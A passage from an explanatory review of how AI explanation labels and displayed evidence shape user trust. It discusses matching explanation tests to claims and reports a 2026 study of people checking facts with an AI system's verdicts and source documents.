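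They conclude more firmly that the best reference profile is an applicant who was only just approved, because a notice should show where an application fell short. The bank's method allows this, although its published example uses a much stronger applicant.

Matching the test to the claim, as Shanklin and colleagues propose, works well for chips. The evidence-only test supports the label "the model gives the same answer from this text alone", but not "these sentences contributed most". However, a company could choose whichever label fits the test its chips already pass. Shanklin and colleagues require the setting to justify the choice, although their own example shows that the setting sometimes doesn't determine which label to use. Matching the test to the claim also doesn't address the problems of wrappers or unfamiliar inputs.

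### What readers infer from displayed evidence

The meaning of a chip also depends on how people read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use evidence when an AI system helps them check facts. The 208 participants each judged eight claims. For each claim, they saw the system's verdict and its certainty, could open the two documents the system had used, and chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group also got a written explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the system's certainty, and a third got neither. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

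Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to these rates. Participants said they relied on the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than on anything else, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, people clicked on source links only 10–28% of the time. But every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't measure how much the evidence improved people's decisions.

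Some participants judged the system by whether its verdict followed from the evidence. One wrote that they had "considered whether the AI's decision was based off the evidence" and trusted the system less when the two conflicted. This was reasonable because the system had received exactly the documents shown as evidence. Users may reason the same way about chips, but a classifier reads the whole ticket and may have based its answer on a sentence that isn't shown.

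Each explanation of the verdict began with a statement that it listed the parts of the evidence "with the most impact" on the verdict. Warren and colleagues had prompted the language model for these explanations and lightly edited them, a process that doesn't measure impact. Participants still rated them more useful than the version without an explanation, at 5.1 against 4.7 out of 7. High ratings from users are therefore no evidence that a claim about influence is true. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

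The experiment hid the documents' sources, so participants also looked for signs of reliability in the text. Some trusted evidence more if it contained statistics. A chip with a precise percentage may therefore influence readers more than it influenced the classifier.

Explanations made people read less. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, and that people may find it harder to spot in longer or more complex documents.
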